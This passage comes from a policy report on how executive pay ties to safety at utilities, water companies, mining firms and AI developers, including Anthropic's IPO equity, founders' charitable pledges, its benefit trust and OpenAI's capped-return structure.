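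The penalty for deaths was much smaller. PG&E had four serious injuries in 2025, exactly its target, but the injury measure scored zero because a contractor and a member of the public died. That cost Poppe $210,000, or 1.4% of her target pay.

A deadly wildfire would cost her more, but would not necessarily eliminate her bonus. If PG&E's equipment starts a fire that kills someone or damages more than 500 structures, the first measure in the table drops to zero. The injury measure also drops to zero if a member of the public dies because equipment failed. The injury measure was already at zero in 2025, so such a fire would have reduced that year's payout to 111.5%, still above target, if the other results had stayed the same. The "core" earnings PG&E uses for bonuses might not fall much either, because they exclude some wildfire costs. The directors can reduce any bonus to zero, but the formula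 does not require them to.

PG&E also changed its share awards after the Eaton fire of January 2025, which it did not cause and which burned outside its territory, in Southern California, but which pushed down its share price. The next month, its directors decided that the 2025 awards would use the average of three one-year shareholder returns instead of the return over the full three years, so that one bad year would matter less. PG&E returned to the three-year measure for its 2026 awards. Economic theory gives some support for removing luck from pay, but executives gain if directors remove only the bad luck.

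### Objections to easy targets

Critics have complained since the first reviews that the regulator approves weak plans. CEJA (2020), an environmental justice group, objected that Southern California Edison based 55% of its executives' evaluation on matters other than safety and set vague goals, such as reducing the "risk of catastrophic wildfire". The regulator, then a division of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), agreed that such criticisms "have merit", according to TURN. It still approved the plans of Edison and SDG&E "minimally and conditionally", saying it had too little time for a proper public process. The CPUC approved PG&E's plan on similar terms.

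The Public Advocates Office (2021), the CPUC's independent consumer advocate, raised the most detailed objections. It compared PG&E's proposed targets with the company's past results and found that 10 of the 21 measures did not appear to demand significant improvement. The target for the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant was a score of 87.5, although the plant had not scored below 92.5 in five years. PG&E also proposed to double the payout for very small gains. For example, strengthening 1,190 miles of power lines instead of 1,140, or 4.4% more, would have doubled the part of the award tied to that work.

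Counting miles also gives managers a reason to choose the easiest miles, even if other lines are more likely to start a fire. According to TURN, a court-appointed monitor found in 2020 that PG&E was putting its milestones ahead of its highest-risk work.

The regulator has since asked for more information. Energy Safety's *Executive Compensation* page lists a public workshop in September 2021 and the first approved guidelines in February 2022, about 20 months after the regulator promised a fuller process. The page also shows that the regulator rejected the plan of Bear Valley, a small utility, in April 2021 and approved a revised one four months later.

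Some of PG&E's targets have become harder, including the one for Diablo Canyon, which rose to 97.5 by 2025. But raising core earnings from $1.48 to $1.50 a share was enough to double the payout for that measure. A target for power cuts may have become easier. PG&E's result for the awards covering 2023–2025 was 223.7 minutes without power per customer, yet its 2025–2027 awards pay the maximum for 244.4 minutes. Unless PG&E changed how it counts power cuts, executives could earn the maximum for a worse result than before.

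The regulator did not approve PG&E's 2025 executive pay plan until December 2025. By then, its decision could no longer influence how executives worked that year, and rejecting the plan would have changed the rules after they had done the work.

### Edison's pay after the Eaton fire

The Eaton fire killed 19 people and destroyed much of Altadena, near Los Angeles. The leading theory is that it started when an idle Southern California Edison transmission line briefly carried current again, though Utility Dive reported in February 2026 that the cause was still officially undetermined. Edison denies acting negligently.

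The directors reduced bonuses without waiting for an official finding. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Edison International's chief executive and the two top executives of its utility lost 40% of their bonuses, while other senior executives lost about 20%. Pasadena Now's *Edison Executives Lose $2 Million in Bonuses Over Eaton Fire* (2026) put the total for six executives at an estimated $2 million.

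Their total pay rose anyway. Petersen reports in *Edison executive pay soars despite devastating Eaton fire* that Pedro Pizarro, the parent company's chief executive, lost more than $1 million of his bonus but still received $16.6 million in total, 20% more than in 2024. Steven Powell, who runs the utility, lost $442,000, yet his pay rose from $3.9 million to $6.5 million. Edison ties most executive pay to financial results, and its profit rose from $1.3 billion to $4.5 billion. Petersen attributes the increase partly to the 2019 law, which protects utilities against wildfire costs. The law therefore helped raise the profits that determine most of the executives' pay, although it was also meant to penalize them for unsafe conduct.

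Pizarro did lose money on his shares. Edison's share price fell from about $80 to $50 after the fire and had recovered to about $73 by March 2026. Edison's 2026 proxy statement lists about 322,000 shares in his name or in a family trust, so a fall from $80 to $73 would reduce their value by about $2.3 million, more than twice the amount cut from his bonus. But he could recover that loss if the share price rose, whether or not the power lines became safer.

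Edison also said that the bonus cuts were "not a reflection of the performance of the company or these executives". That statement may be sensible while hundreds of victims are suing, but it makes it harder for executives to learn from the cuts, because the company has not identified anything they should have done differently.

### The ban on water bonuses

The water regulator, Ofwat, began by controlling who paid for bonuses. Water Magazine's *73% of bonus payments will not be paid for by customers* (2024) reports Ofwat's November 2024 announcement that customers would not fund 73% of executives' performance pay. Wisbech Standard's *Water companies blocked using customer cash bonuses* reports that this came to £6.8 million across nine companies. Six had volunteered to charge shareholders instead, and Ofwat blocked the other three from charging customers. Executives could still receive the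 money, so this rule gave them little personal reason to prevent pollution.

The Water (Special Measures) Act 2025 let Ofwat forbid the payments themselves. Ofwat's rule took effect on June 6, 2025, according to Smart Water Magazine's *UK government grants Ofwat new powers* (2025). As Mitchell (2025), in *Ofwat imposes performance-related pay prohibitions*, explains, a company may not give performance pay if it:

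- has a category 1 pollution incident, the most serious kind
- receives the lowest rating, one star, from the Environment Agency
- breaches its licence or a principal statutory duty
- has a criminal conviction

Workplace Journal's *Government cracks down on water company bonuses amid environmental failings* (2025) lists failure to keep a minimum credit rating as another ground for banning bonuses. Ofwat can order a company to recover a bonus paid in breach of the ban.

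In the first year, the ban covered Anglian Water, Southern Water, Thames Water, United Utilities, Wessex Water and Yorkshire Water. Without it, they could have paid more than £4 million in bonuses between them. The government applied the ban to the financial year that began in April 2024, which had already ended when the rule took effect. The ban could therefore punish failures in that year, but could deter them only to the extent that executives had expected the law.

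Ofwat has since proposed widening the ban. Executives at companies that supply water but do not handle sewage would also lose performance pay after a category 1 incident affecting water, starting with the 2026–27 financial year, according to LexisNexis' *Ofwat consults on updates to performance related executive pay prohibition rule*.

### Money from elsewhere

Most water companies belong to a parent company, which can also pay their executives. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that Yorkshire Water's chief executive, Nicola Shaw, had received £1.3 million over two years from its parent, Kelda Holdings. Yorkshire Water said the fees were for work she did for the parent. The fees started before the bonus ban, so they weren't created to avoid it, but they show how easily a parent can pay an executive outside the regulated company.

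A company that triggers the ban must take reasonable steps to ensure that its directors do not receive performance pay from elsewhere. Mitchell reported that in 2026 Ofwat wrote to the directors in charge of pay at every company to remind them of their obligations. Ofwat also complained that companies had not been open about their pay decisions, and in March it finalised new reporting requirements for the 2025–26 financial year.

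The ban covers only performance pay, so better reporting will not remove every loophole. A fixed fee from a parent company or a payment for staying in the job may not count. Thames Water told members of Parliament in 2025 that it had paid 21 senior managers about £2.5 million in retention payments that April. A company could also raise salaries, as EU banks did when regulators capped bonuses. Executives would then have less pay at risk if the company had another spill.

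### Approval compared with a ban

Ofwat needs much less expertise to make its decision than Energy Safety does. To enforce the ban, Ofwat has to know whether a company had a conviction, a low rating or a serious spill, and other public bodies usually establish those facts. Energy Safety has to judge whether a target is demanding, which requires years of past results and some idea of what the company could achieve. Companies do not always provide those results. When the Public Advocates Office asked in 2021 for five years of data, SDG&E gave two years for some measures and none for others.

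Companies can weaken either system. In California, they can propose easy targets before the year starts or limit which managers count as executives. SDG&E listed six executives in 2023, though its website named 20 people in leadership positions. The parent company is a gap there too. PG&E notes that the pay conditions cover only the utility's own executives, though it voluntarily applies similar terms at its parent company. Ofwat's triggers are harder to soften, so companies have more reason to move pay outside its rules than to dispute the targets.

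California's system can reward small improvements, whereas the ban is all or nothing. One category 1 spill removes the directors' whole bonus for the year, so a second has no further effect on it. The ban is also harder on large companies. Suppose two companies take equal care, but one is ten times bigger and averages two such spills a year while the other averages 0.2. If spills happen independently, the bigger company will lose its bonuses in about 86% of years and the smaller one in about 18%. Directors who expect to lose the bonus anyway have little financial reason to prevent the next spill. But they also have little reason to cut maintenance to earn a profit bonus, which was Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage.

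The penalties also fall on different people. If Energy Safety refuses to approve a plan, the utility could lose protection worth billions of dollars, which makes refusal a drastic step. By law, an existing certificate stays valid until the regulator decides on a new one, so the regulator can demand changes without immediately removing that protection. Ofwat's ban takes money only from executives, which makes it easier to use but gives shareholders less reason to care.

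Water companies say they need bonuses to recruit. Chris Weston, the head of Thames Water, argued in December 2024 that the company had to offer "competitive packages", according to MoneyWeek's *Water companies blocked from using customer money to pay bonuses*. The argument is strongest for a company in trouble, since a new chief executive might lose a bonus because of pipes that predecessors neglected. However, neither regulator has shown how its rules affect recruitment, and companies have an interest in exaggerating the problem. California's rules probably deter candidates less, because they do not limit the amount of pay. PG&E even made 30% of its 2025 share awards depend only on staying in the job, partly to retain executives.

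### What fires and spills can show so far

Catastrophic fires are too rare and too dependent on the weather to show quickly whether a utility has become safer. A filing published by the CPUC points out that a fall from two such fires in one year to none in the next does not imply a dramatic improvement.

PG&E had no major fires in the four years to 2025. If it still averaged one a year, the chance of four years without one would be about 2%. If it averaged one every two years, the chance would be about 14%. PG&E has therefore probably become safer than a company that averages one major fire a year, though mild weather could also explain some of the improvement.

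That does not show that pay was responsible. PG&E also buried more than 1,200 miles of power lines, installed hundreds of fire-detecting cameras and added devices that limit the extent of safety power cuts. The pay rules may have encouraged some of this work, but so did bankruptcy, lawsuits and other regulations. The three big utilities came under the law at the same time, so researchers cannot compare them with a similar Californian company that the rules did not cover. The Eaton fire is equally weak evidence that the rules failed, since a single fire can happen even if the risk has fallen.

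Pollution is easier to study because it is more common. The Environment Agency counted 75 serious incidents at English water companies in 2024, up from 47 in 2023. If incidents are independent, a yearly count of about 75 would usually vary by chance between 58 and 92, so a fall to 40 would mean that something had changed. But heavy rain, new sewers and more inspections also affect the count, and companies that only supply water are a poor comparison because they have no sewers to overflow. The first full calendar year under the ban is 2026, and the count for that year will not be complete until it ends.

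## Whether publishing pay and safety records changes conduct

The regulators in California and England intervene directly in how utilities pay their executives. A milder approach is to make companies publish information and leave investors, workers or the public to respond. Two US studies suggest that publishing safety records makes workplaces safer. The evidence on publishing executives' pay is less encouraging, and some of it suggests that disclosure pushes pay up.

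### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed that summer, required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. According to *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, the reports must cover deaths, specified health and safety violations, inspectors' orders and citations, and related legal actions. Owners must also promptly tell investors when an inspector issues an imminent danger order, which requires miners to leave an area where a hazard could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

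These records were already public elsewhere, so *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could test whether it matters where a company publishes them. It compared mines with SEC-registered owners to other mines. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, a commentary on the study, reports that it covered 151 registered owners. After the rule, their mines had about 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer injuries than the other mines. A conference summary by Christensen and colleagues puts both reductions at about 11%.

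The fall in citations makes it less likely that companies were just hiding injuries, because government inspectors write the citations. Labour productivity also seems to have fallen, which suggests the mines gave up some output to work more carefully. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, output and safety competed for the same effort, at least in the short run.

Investors apparently paid more attention to the records once companies included them in financial reports. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that disclosing an imminent danger order was associated with an average fall of 0.39% in the company's value. The hypothetical chief executive with a $10 million share award would lose only $39,000 from such a fall, about a quarter of what a missed safety target would cost. If the fall in the share price is a good guide to managers' own losses,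 they were probably also responding to other pressures, such as awkward questions from investors.

The explosion itself could also explain the results. Massey Energy, which owned the mine, was a listed company, so boards and investors may have watched other listed mining companies more closely even without the new rule. Comparing listed companies with unregistered owners would not remove that effect. Because the study measured citations and ordinary injuries, it also cannot show whether publication prevents explosions.

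### Press releases about violations

In 2009, OSHA began sending a press release to local media and trade publications whenever a company's violations led to a fine of at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

The press-release threshold created a natural experiment, because a factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to estimate how the publicity affected other workplaces. They complied substantially better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

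An inspection mostly affects the employer that OSHA visits, but a press release about the fine can also prompt nearby employers in the same industry to fix their own machines. Economists call this effect on other employers general deterrence. It is especially useful for rare disasters, because a company can respond to another company's failure before it has one of its own. OSHA still has to inspect a workplace before it can publicise a fine, so press releases cannot replace inspections. People might also stop reading the press releases if OSHA issued one for every small violation.

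Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from workers rather than investors. Workers who read about dangerous conditions might demand higher pay, join a union or leave. The American Economic Association notes in an article on the study that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect, although workers now share complaints on social media too.

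Publicity can also encourage the wrong response. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery in the 1990s, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues found that hospitals and surgeons shifted the operation towards healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. A company that has to publish its injury rate could similarly lower it by handing dangerous work to contractors. Companies have less opportunity to manipulate OSHA's press releases, because inspectors choose what to look at and decide whether the company broke the law.

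### What US companies say about pay and risk

Listed companies in the US have had to disclose some information about executive pay since the 1930s. Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes New Executive Comp Disclosure Rules* (2026) traces how the rules grew. In 1992, the SEC required companies to report pay in standard tables, and in 2006 it also required them to explain at greater length how they decide pay. The Dodd-Frank Act then required them to compare executives' pay with company performance and with the pay of a typical employee.

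The rule most relevant to safety is the SEC's *Proxy Disclosure Enhancements* (2009), adopted after the financial crisis. It requires a company to discuss its pay practices for all employees, not just executives, if those practices create risks that are "reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect" on the company. In principle, this could cover a drilling crew's bonus for speed as well as the chief executive's shares.

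In practice, a company decides for itself whether its pay is risky enough to discuss. *Survey* (Burek, Engel and Malafis, 2010) covers the proxy statements of 85 Fortune 500 companies in the first year of the rule. Of these, 75 made some statement about their assessment of pay risk. But a company can satisfy readers with one sentence saying that it looked and found no material risk, and a board that had missed a dangerous incentive could write that sentence in good faith.

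Investors did not find the explanations helpful. In a 2015 survey by Stanford's Rock Center for Corporate Governance and two other organisations, described in the National Law Review, 65% of institutional investors said the relation between pay and risk was "not at all" clear, and only 38% thought companies disclosed pay clearly and effectively. But 48% said proxy statements were already too long and difficult to read, so longer explanations would probably not have helped.

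The rule also covers only harm to the company. Suppose a bonus encourages shortcuts that could cause $10 billion of damage, but the company's own expected loss is too small to be material. The company would have no duty to discuss the bonus, even though outsiders would have good reason to want to know about it.

### Whether disclosure raises pay

The economist Alexandre Mas studied the effect of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which led to the disclosure of top executives' pay at US listed companies. He found that average chief executive pay did not fall, although supporters of disclosure often hope that embarrassment will keep pay down. If anything, it rose relative to the pay of other very high earners.

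One explanation is that boards use the published figures as a benchmark. Suppose five similar companies pay their chief executives $8 million, $9 million, $10 million, $11 million and $12 million, an average of $10 million. Once the figures are public, no board wants to pay below the median, so the two lowest-paying companies raise pay to $10 million. The average rises to $10.6 million, although nobody has performed better. If every board aims for at least $11 million, the second-highest of the original figures, the average rises to $11.2 million.

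Brandon Gipper also found in 2021 that executive pay increased after the SEC expanded its disclosure rules in 2006. Those rules also made companies name the peers they used as pay benchmarks. Faulkender and Yang found in 2013 that the practice of picking highly paid peers continued and even intensified at companies with weaker oversight, although disclosure should have discouraged it. Benchmarking may not explain the whole increase, because executives may also have demanded more pay in return for the greater scrutiny or riskier contracts that came with the new rules.

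Disclosure had the opposite effect in Californian cities, which the state required to post salaries online in 2010. Mas found that top managers' pay fell by about 7% compared with cities that had already published it, and that their quit rate rose by 75%. Voters dislike high public salaries and can remove the politicians who approve them, while shareholders in a large company may care little about a few extra million dollars for the chief executive if profits are good.

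### What shareholder votes add

Advisory votes on pay, known as say-on-pay votes, let shareholders respond to published pay reports. Ferri and Maber studied the UK, which introduced the votes in 2002, and found that companies facing heavy opposition removed terms that rewarded failure, such as generous severance. Correa and Lel compared 38 countries between 2001 and 2012 and found that chief executives' pay grew more slowly and followed performance more closely after say-on-pay laws were passed. Countries often pass these laws together with other governance reforms, so the votes may not explain all of the change.

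US shareholders cast one vote on the whole pay package, and they usually approve it by a large majority. A shareholder who likes a chief executive's profit targets but thinks the safety target is too easy can't vote against the safety target alone. Badawi and Bartlett found more opposition at companies that had met all their ESG targets, so shareholders do sometimes seem to notice easy targets, but this doesn't show that voting makes plants safer.

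### The SEC's plan to cut pay disclosure

The SEC began reviewing its pay disclosure rules in 2025 with a request for comments and a roundtable. According to Morrison Foerster, companies complained about cost and complexity, while investors supported the current rules more but agreed that the disclosures were repetitive. In January 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026) extended the review to the SEC's other non-financial disclosure rules, with the aim of no longer requiring companies to disclose immaterial information.

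Two proposals followed, in May and November. The first would exempt about 81% of listed and other registered companies from explaining their pay decisions in detail and holding say-on-pay votes, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026). The full rules would apply to about 19% of companies, down from about 51% now. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that the proposal would make reduced disclosure a permanent default, though Congress had designed it as a temporary concession for newly listed companies.

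The threshold for full disclosure would rise to $2 billion in publicly held shares. The exempted companies would be small by market value, since those still under the full rules account for about 93.5% of the value of publicly traded shares, the National Law Review reports. But market value is a poor guide to the damage a company could do. A chemical company worth $1 billion would fall below the threshold and could have a plant next to a town.

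Under the November proposal, companies of every size would no longer have to discuss pay practices that create material risk. *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* explains that the proposal would also end a requirement to list the most important performance measures behind executives' pay. Larger companies would still have to describe the material elements of pay and how they determine the amounts. A condition that could cancel the whole bonus would probably count as material, but a security target worth 1% of total pay, like Microsoft's, might not.

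Shareholders would also vote on the pay of fewer executives. Baker Botts' *Less Is More?* (2026) notes that the say-on-pay vote would cover only the chief executive and the finance chief. Boeing's shareholders, for instance, would no longer vote on the pay of Stephanie Pope, the head of its commercial unit.

One part of the proposal would require companies to track each share award in a single table, from the grant date until the executive earns it or it expires. Many investors now find it hard to trace an award through separate tables. The new table could make it easier for them to see whether an executive lost shares after an accident, although the company might not say why.

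Less disclosure might also slow the rise in pay that benchmarking causes. Hughes Hubbard's *SEC Proposes Less Public Company Compensation Disclosure* predicts that the May proposal will limit the public data available for comparing pay. But consultants sell private pay surveys to boards, so boards could continue benchmarking while shareholders lose the figures they need to question it.

Comments on the November proposal are due by January 19, 2027. If the SEC adopts it that year, most companies would first have to follow the new rules in 2029, though they could start a year earlier. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) warns that the reforms may not outlast the current administration.

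### The European rule on sustainability and pay

EU reporting standards adopted in 2023 require a company to state whether and how sustainability results affect the pay of its directors and top managers. If they do, the company must give the proportion of variable pay that depends on them, which many US companies leave out. Companies for which workplace safety is a material issue must also report deaths and the rate of recordable accidents per million hours worked. Readers can therefore compare a company's pay terms with its safety record. US accident rates are given per 200,000 hours, so a US rate of 0.8 equals an EU rate of 4.

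"Sustainability" covers much more than safety, though. Two companies could each tie 20% of variable pay to it, one by measuring only explosions and leaks and the other by measuring only carbon emissions and diversity. Readers could tell the two apart only if the companies described their individual targets.

The EU has since reduced the number of companies that must report. A 2025 law postponed the duty for most of them, and a 2026 simplification law limited it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual revenue. The EU's technical advisers also drafted shorter standards, which kept a disclosure on incentive schemes. A chemical company with 800 employees no longer has to report under these rules, even if its plant is dangerous.

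A 2017 directive on shareholders' rights separately requires EU companies with listed shares to publish a pay policy and a yearly pay report, and shareholders vote on both. The policy must name the financial and, where appropriate, non-financial criteria for variable pay. Listed companies that fall below the new thresholds therefore still have to publish some information, but the directive does not require a single figure for how much pay depends on safety.

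### When publication works

With both the mine rule and OSHA's press releases, people could compare companies on the published measure, someone who saw it could act on it, and the company stood to lose from their reaction.

| | Mine safety records | OSHA press releases | Executives' safety pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can compare | Citations, orders, injuries and deaths | Violations and fines | Targets that differ between companies, often without weights |
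| Who can act | Investors | Workers | Shareholders, mainly through an advisory vote |
| Cost to the company | A fall in value, 0.39% on average after a danger order | Demands or departures by workers | Usually small, unless there is a scandal |

Executives' safety pay is hard to compare because boards design their own measures and may leave out targets or weights, as Microsoft and Boeing did. A regulator could require every company to publish the weight, target, result and payout for each safety measure. This would help, but a 20% weight on recordable injuries would still look more impressive than a 10% weight on overdue pipe inspections, even though the 10% weight might prevent more deaths.

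Shareholders also may not act on these disclosures, because limited liability leaves other people to bear part of the losses from a disaster. Workers have a stronger interest in safety, but few read proxy statements, and they learn less about the danger they face from a bonus formula than from a fine for an unguarded machine.

Disclosure usually does a company little harm until there is a scandal. Transocean's published bonuses drew public criticism and questions from SEC staff, but only after the Deepwater Horizon had exploded.

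Companies could make pay and safety records easier to use by printing deaths and major leaks next to the pay each executive lost because of them. Readers of PG&E's proxy statement can calculate how much pay its chief executive lost because of two deaths, but they have to do the arithmetic themselves. Publishing the amount would put pressure on the company only if someone with influence over it thought the amount was too small.

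## Pay, equity and mission commitments at AI developers

Outsiders can learn much less about pay at AI developers than about pay at Boeing or PG&E. OpenAI is a private company and publishes no proxy statement. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose pay tables cover only a few top executives of the whole group. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became easier to study in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Its leaders earn very large amounts of stock for staying at the company, and accounts of the prospectus describe no condition that ties any of this stock to safety.

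When a company discloses no safety condition on executive pay, that is stronger evidence that none exists if the company has to describe its executives' pay than if it can keep the terms secret. Anthropic's top executives therefore probably have no significant condition of this kind, while the lack of a disclosed condition at OpenAI is very weak evidence that none exists.

### What Anthropic's leaders have to do for their pay

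Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received $17.96 million in 2025. Financial Express breaks this down into a salary of $654,167, restricted stock units (shares the company promises to deliver later) worth $9.26 million, options worth $4.03 million, and $4.01 million in other benefits, mostly personal security and a share buyback. These items account for the whole sum, so he received no annual bonus. Companies in other industries usually tie safety targets to that bonus.

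To receive the stock units, Amodei had to stay at the company, and the registration statement for the share sale had to take effect. A twelfth of the units were due in February 2026 and the rest quarterly, which would take until late 2028 if the instalments are equal. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* describes the registration requirement as a performance condition, but it only required the company to go public. Private companies often use such a condition so that staff don't owe tax on shares they cannot yet sell. The options vested monthly during 2025.

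Neither condition concerns safety. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic says its executives' equity is meant to retain them and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. The company's clawback policy covers financial restatements, as the SEC's rule requires, so the board could not recover an executive's pay solely because the executive hid dangerous test results.

Losing the job would also cost Amodei little compared with what he owns. If the board dismisses him without cause, he receives two years' salary (about $2.8 million at the current rate) and another year of vesting. Whether a reckless release would count as cause depends on how the contract defines "cause".

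US rules require a company to describe the material terms of its named executives' pay. Anthropic's named executives are Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei and finance chief Krishna Rao. The rules do not require the same detail about the pay of the other five co-founders or the roughly 5,300 staff. Managers may consider safety work when they promote people or grant them more shares, and directors may consider it when they set salaries, but the prospectus would not necessarily mention these practices.

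One Anthropic director could easily connect safety and pay. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, chairs Anthropic's compensation committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that he also sits on the board's safety and risk committee. The compensation committee will therefore know something about safety problems, which many such committees do not, but it has not published any rule for acting on them.

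Staff have a similar arrangement. Most of their stock units vest over four years, and vesting also required the company to go public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic had $23.7 billion in stock unit costs still to recognise after the offering. That is about $4.5 million for each of 5,300 people, though some of the units belong to other service providers and individual holdings vary widely. Anyone who resigns in protest gives up their unvested units.

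Anthropic's co-founders receive equal pay and hold almost equal stakes, which is unusual. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, quotes a pay consultant who expects this to change as pay becomes more closely tied to position. For now, Chris Olah, who leads research into how the models work internally, has about as many shares as the chief executive. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, someone in that job would receive weaker rewards for the company's output. Equal pay and similar stakes remove a financial reason to leave safety research for product work, but they also leave the head of a safety-related team with about $21 billion that depends on the share price.

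### How much the founders' pledge changes

Dario Amodei's yearly pay is small compared with the value of his shares in Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, lists about 240.6 million shares for him, including some options and stock units. Anthropic went public at $83 a share in November 2026 and closed at $87.64 on November 23. At that price, his stake was worth about $21 billion, and a 1% fall in the share price would reduce it by $211 million, nearly 12 times his pay for 2025.

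All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the Associated Press valued the combined gift at $112 billion at the offering price. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

| Share of his stake that Dario Amodei keeps | Value at $87.64 a share | Loss from a 1% fall |
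|---|---|---|
| 100% | $21.1 billion | $211 million |
| 20%, after the pledged gift | $4.2 billion | $42 million |
| 2% | $422 million | $4.2 million |

Even after the gift, a 1% fall in the share price would cost him more than twice his 2025 pay. Before the gift, he would also want a higher share price so that he could give more to charity. Someone who hopes to cure diseases with $17 billion may be as reluctant to delay a profitable product as someone who wants to spend the money on themselves. The pledge weakens the founders' selfish motive for taking risks, but they would still care about the share price.

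The same is true of the employees' giving. Anthropic matches the shares that employees pledge to charity, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones, and about half the staff take part. If a longer-serving employee pledges $1 million in shares, the charity is due $4 million in shares, so a 10% rise in the share price adds $400,000 to the gift.

Anthropic gave 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a charitable fund it owns. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline, apparently the offering price. If so, the next addition would come at about $124.50 a share. This is a generous way to share the gains from AI, but as an incentive it resembles an executive's performance award based on the share price.

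Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund but told the Associated Press he would wait for evidence of what it does, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. His caution concerns whether the money will do good. Even if it does, that would not show how much the promise affects decisions about dangerous models.

The founders also cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering, and other holders are restricted for up to 180 days. These limits are much shorter than the four years for which UK banks must defer senior managers' bonuses. They also don't allow the company to cancel shares, so they are less effective than deferral if a failure comes to light before they expire.

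### Who can stop the founders

Anthropic relies on its ownership structure to protect its mission. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors through a special share that pays nothing. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, kept this arrangement.

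The company intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested". The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, receives a fixed annual fee, so Shah does not lose money if the company delays a model. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat is empty.

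The directors the trust elects do have a financial interest. Under a policy Anthropic adopted in September 2026, each outside director will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, so about three-quarters of the basic pay depends on the share price. The sums are probably too small to sway people as rich as Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who is the board's lead independent director. Still, it would cost Anthropic little to replace the stock with cash, which is how it pays the chair of the trust.

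The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It has to elect directors who are willing to do so, and an empty seat can make dismissal harder. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven board seats in early October, four of which belonged to the trust. With one of those four vacant, each side had three directors and the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others.

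The founders have their own special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. They decide by majority how to use it. Lichtenberg notes that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say. This lets founders honour the pledge without losing control to investors, who might care more about profit. The special share disappears if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

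Employees other than the founders also receive voting shares, called Class E, which pay nothing and carry votes only on certain matters. The blogger thezvi, who read the prospectus in detail, writes that the votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares each employee has pledged to charity. This gives more power to employees who have promised not to keep the money, and little or no say to those who pledge nothing. It probably also favours early employees, since they have the most shares to pledge.

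According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, people with a large financial stake in the share price can override the trustees, who are the only people without one. But the arrangement also protects the company if the trust makes a bad decision or the wrong people gain control of it. thezvi calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the founders may know more about AI risk than the trustees do.

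### OpenAI's return cap and exit agreements

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019, it set up a company that could raise money from investors and give staff a stake, but it capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Any returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

A cap on returns can discourage investors from backing a gamble, but only if the gamble could take them past the cap. Suppose returns are capped at 100 times the original investment. An investment has already grown to 80 times its original value, and the company can take a risk that is equally likely to raise it to 300 times or wipe it out. Without the cap, the average result is 150 times, so the investor favours the risk. With the cap, the average is 50 times, which is less than the investor already has. If the investment has grown only tenfold, and the risk is equally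 likely to triple it or wipe it out, the average is 15 times with or without the cap, so the investor favours the risk either way.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no duty to increase profits. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Altman returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. At the time, OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares that valued it at about $86 billion.

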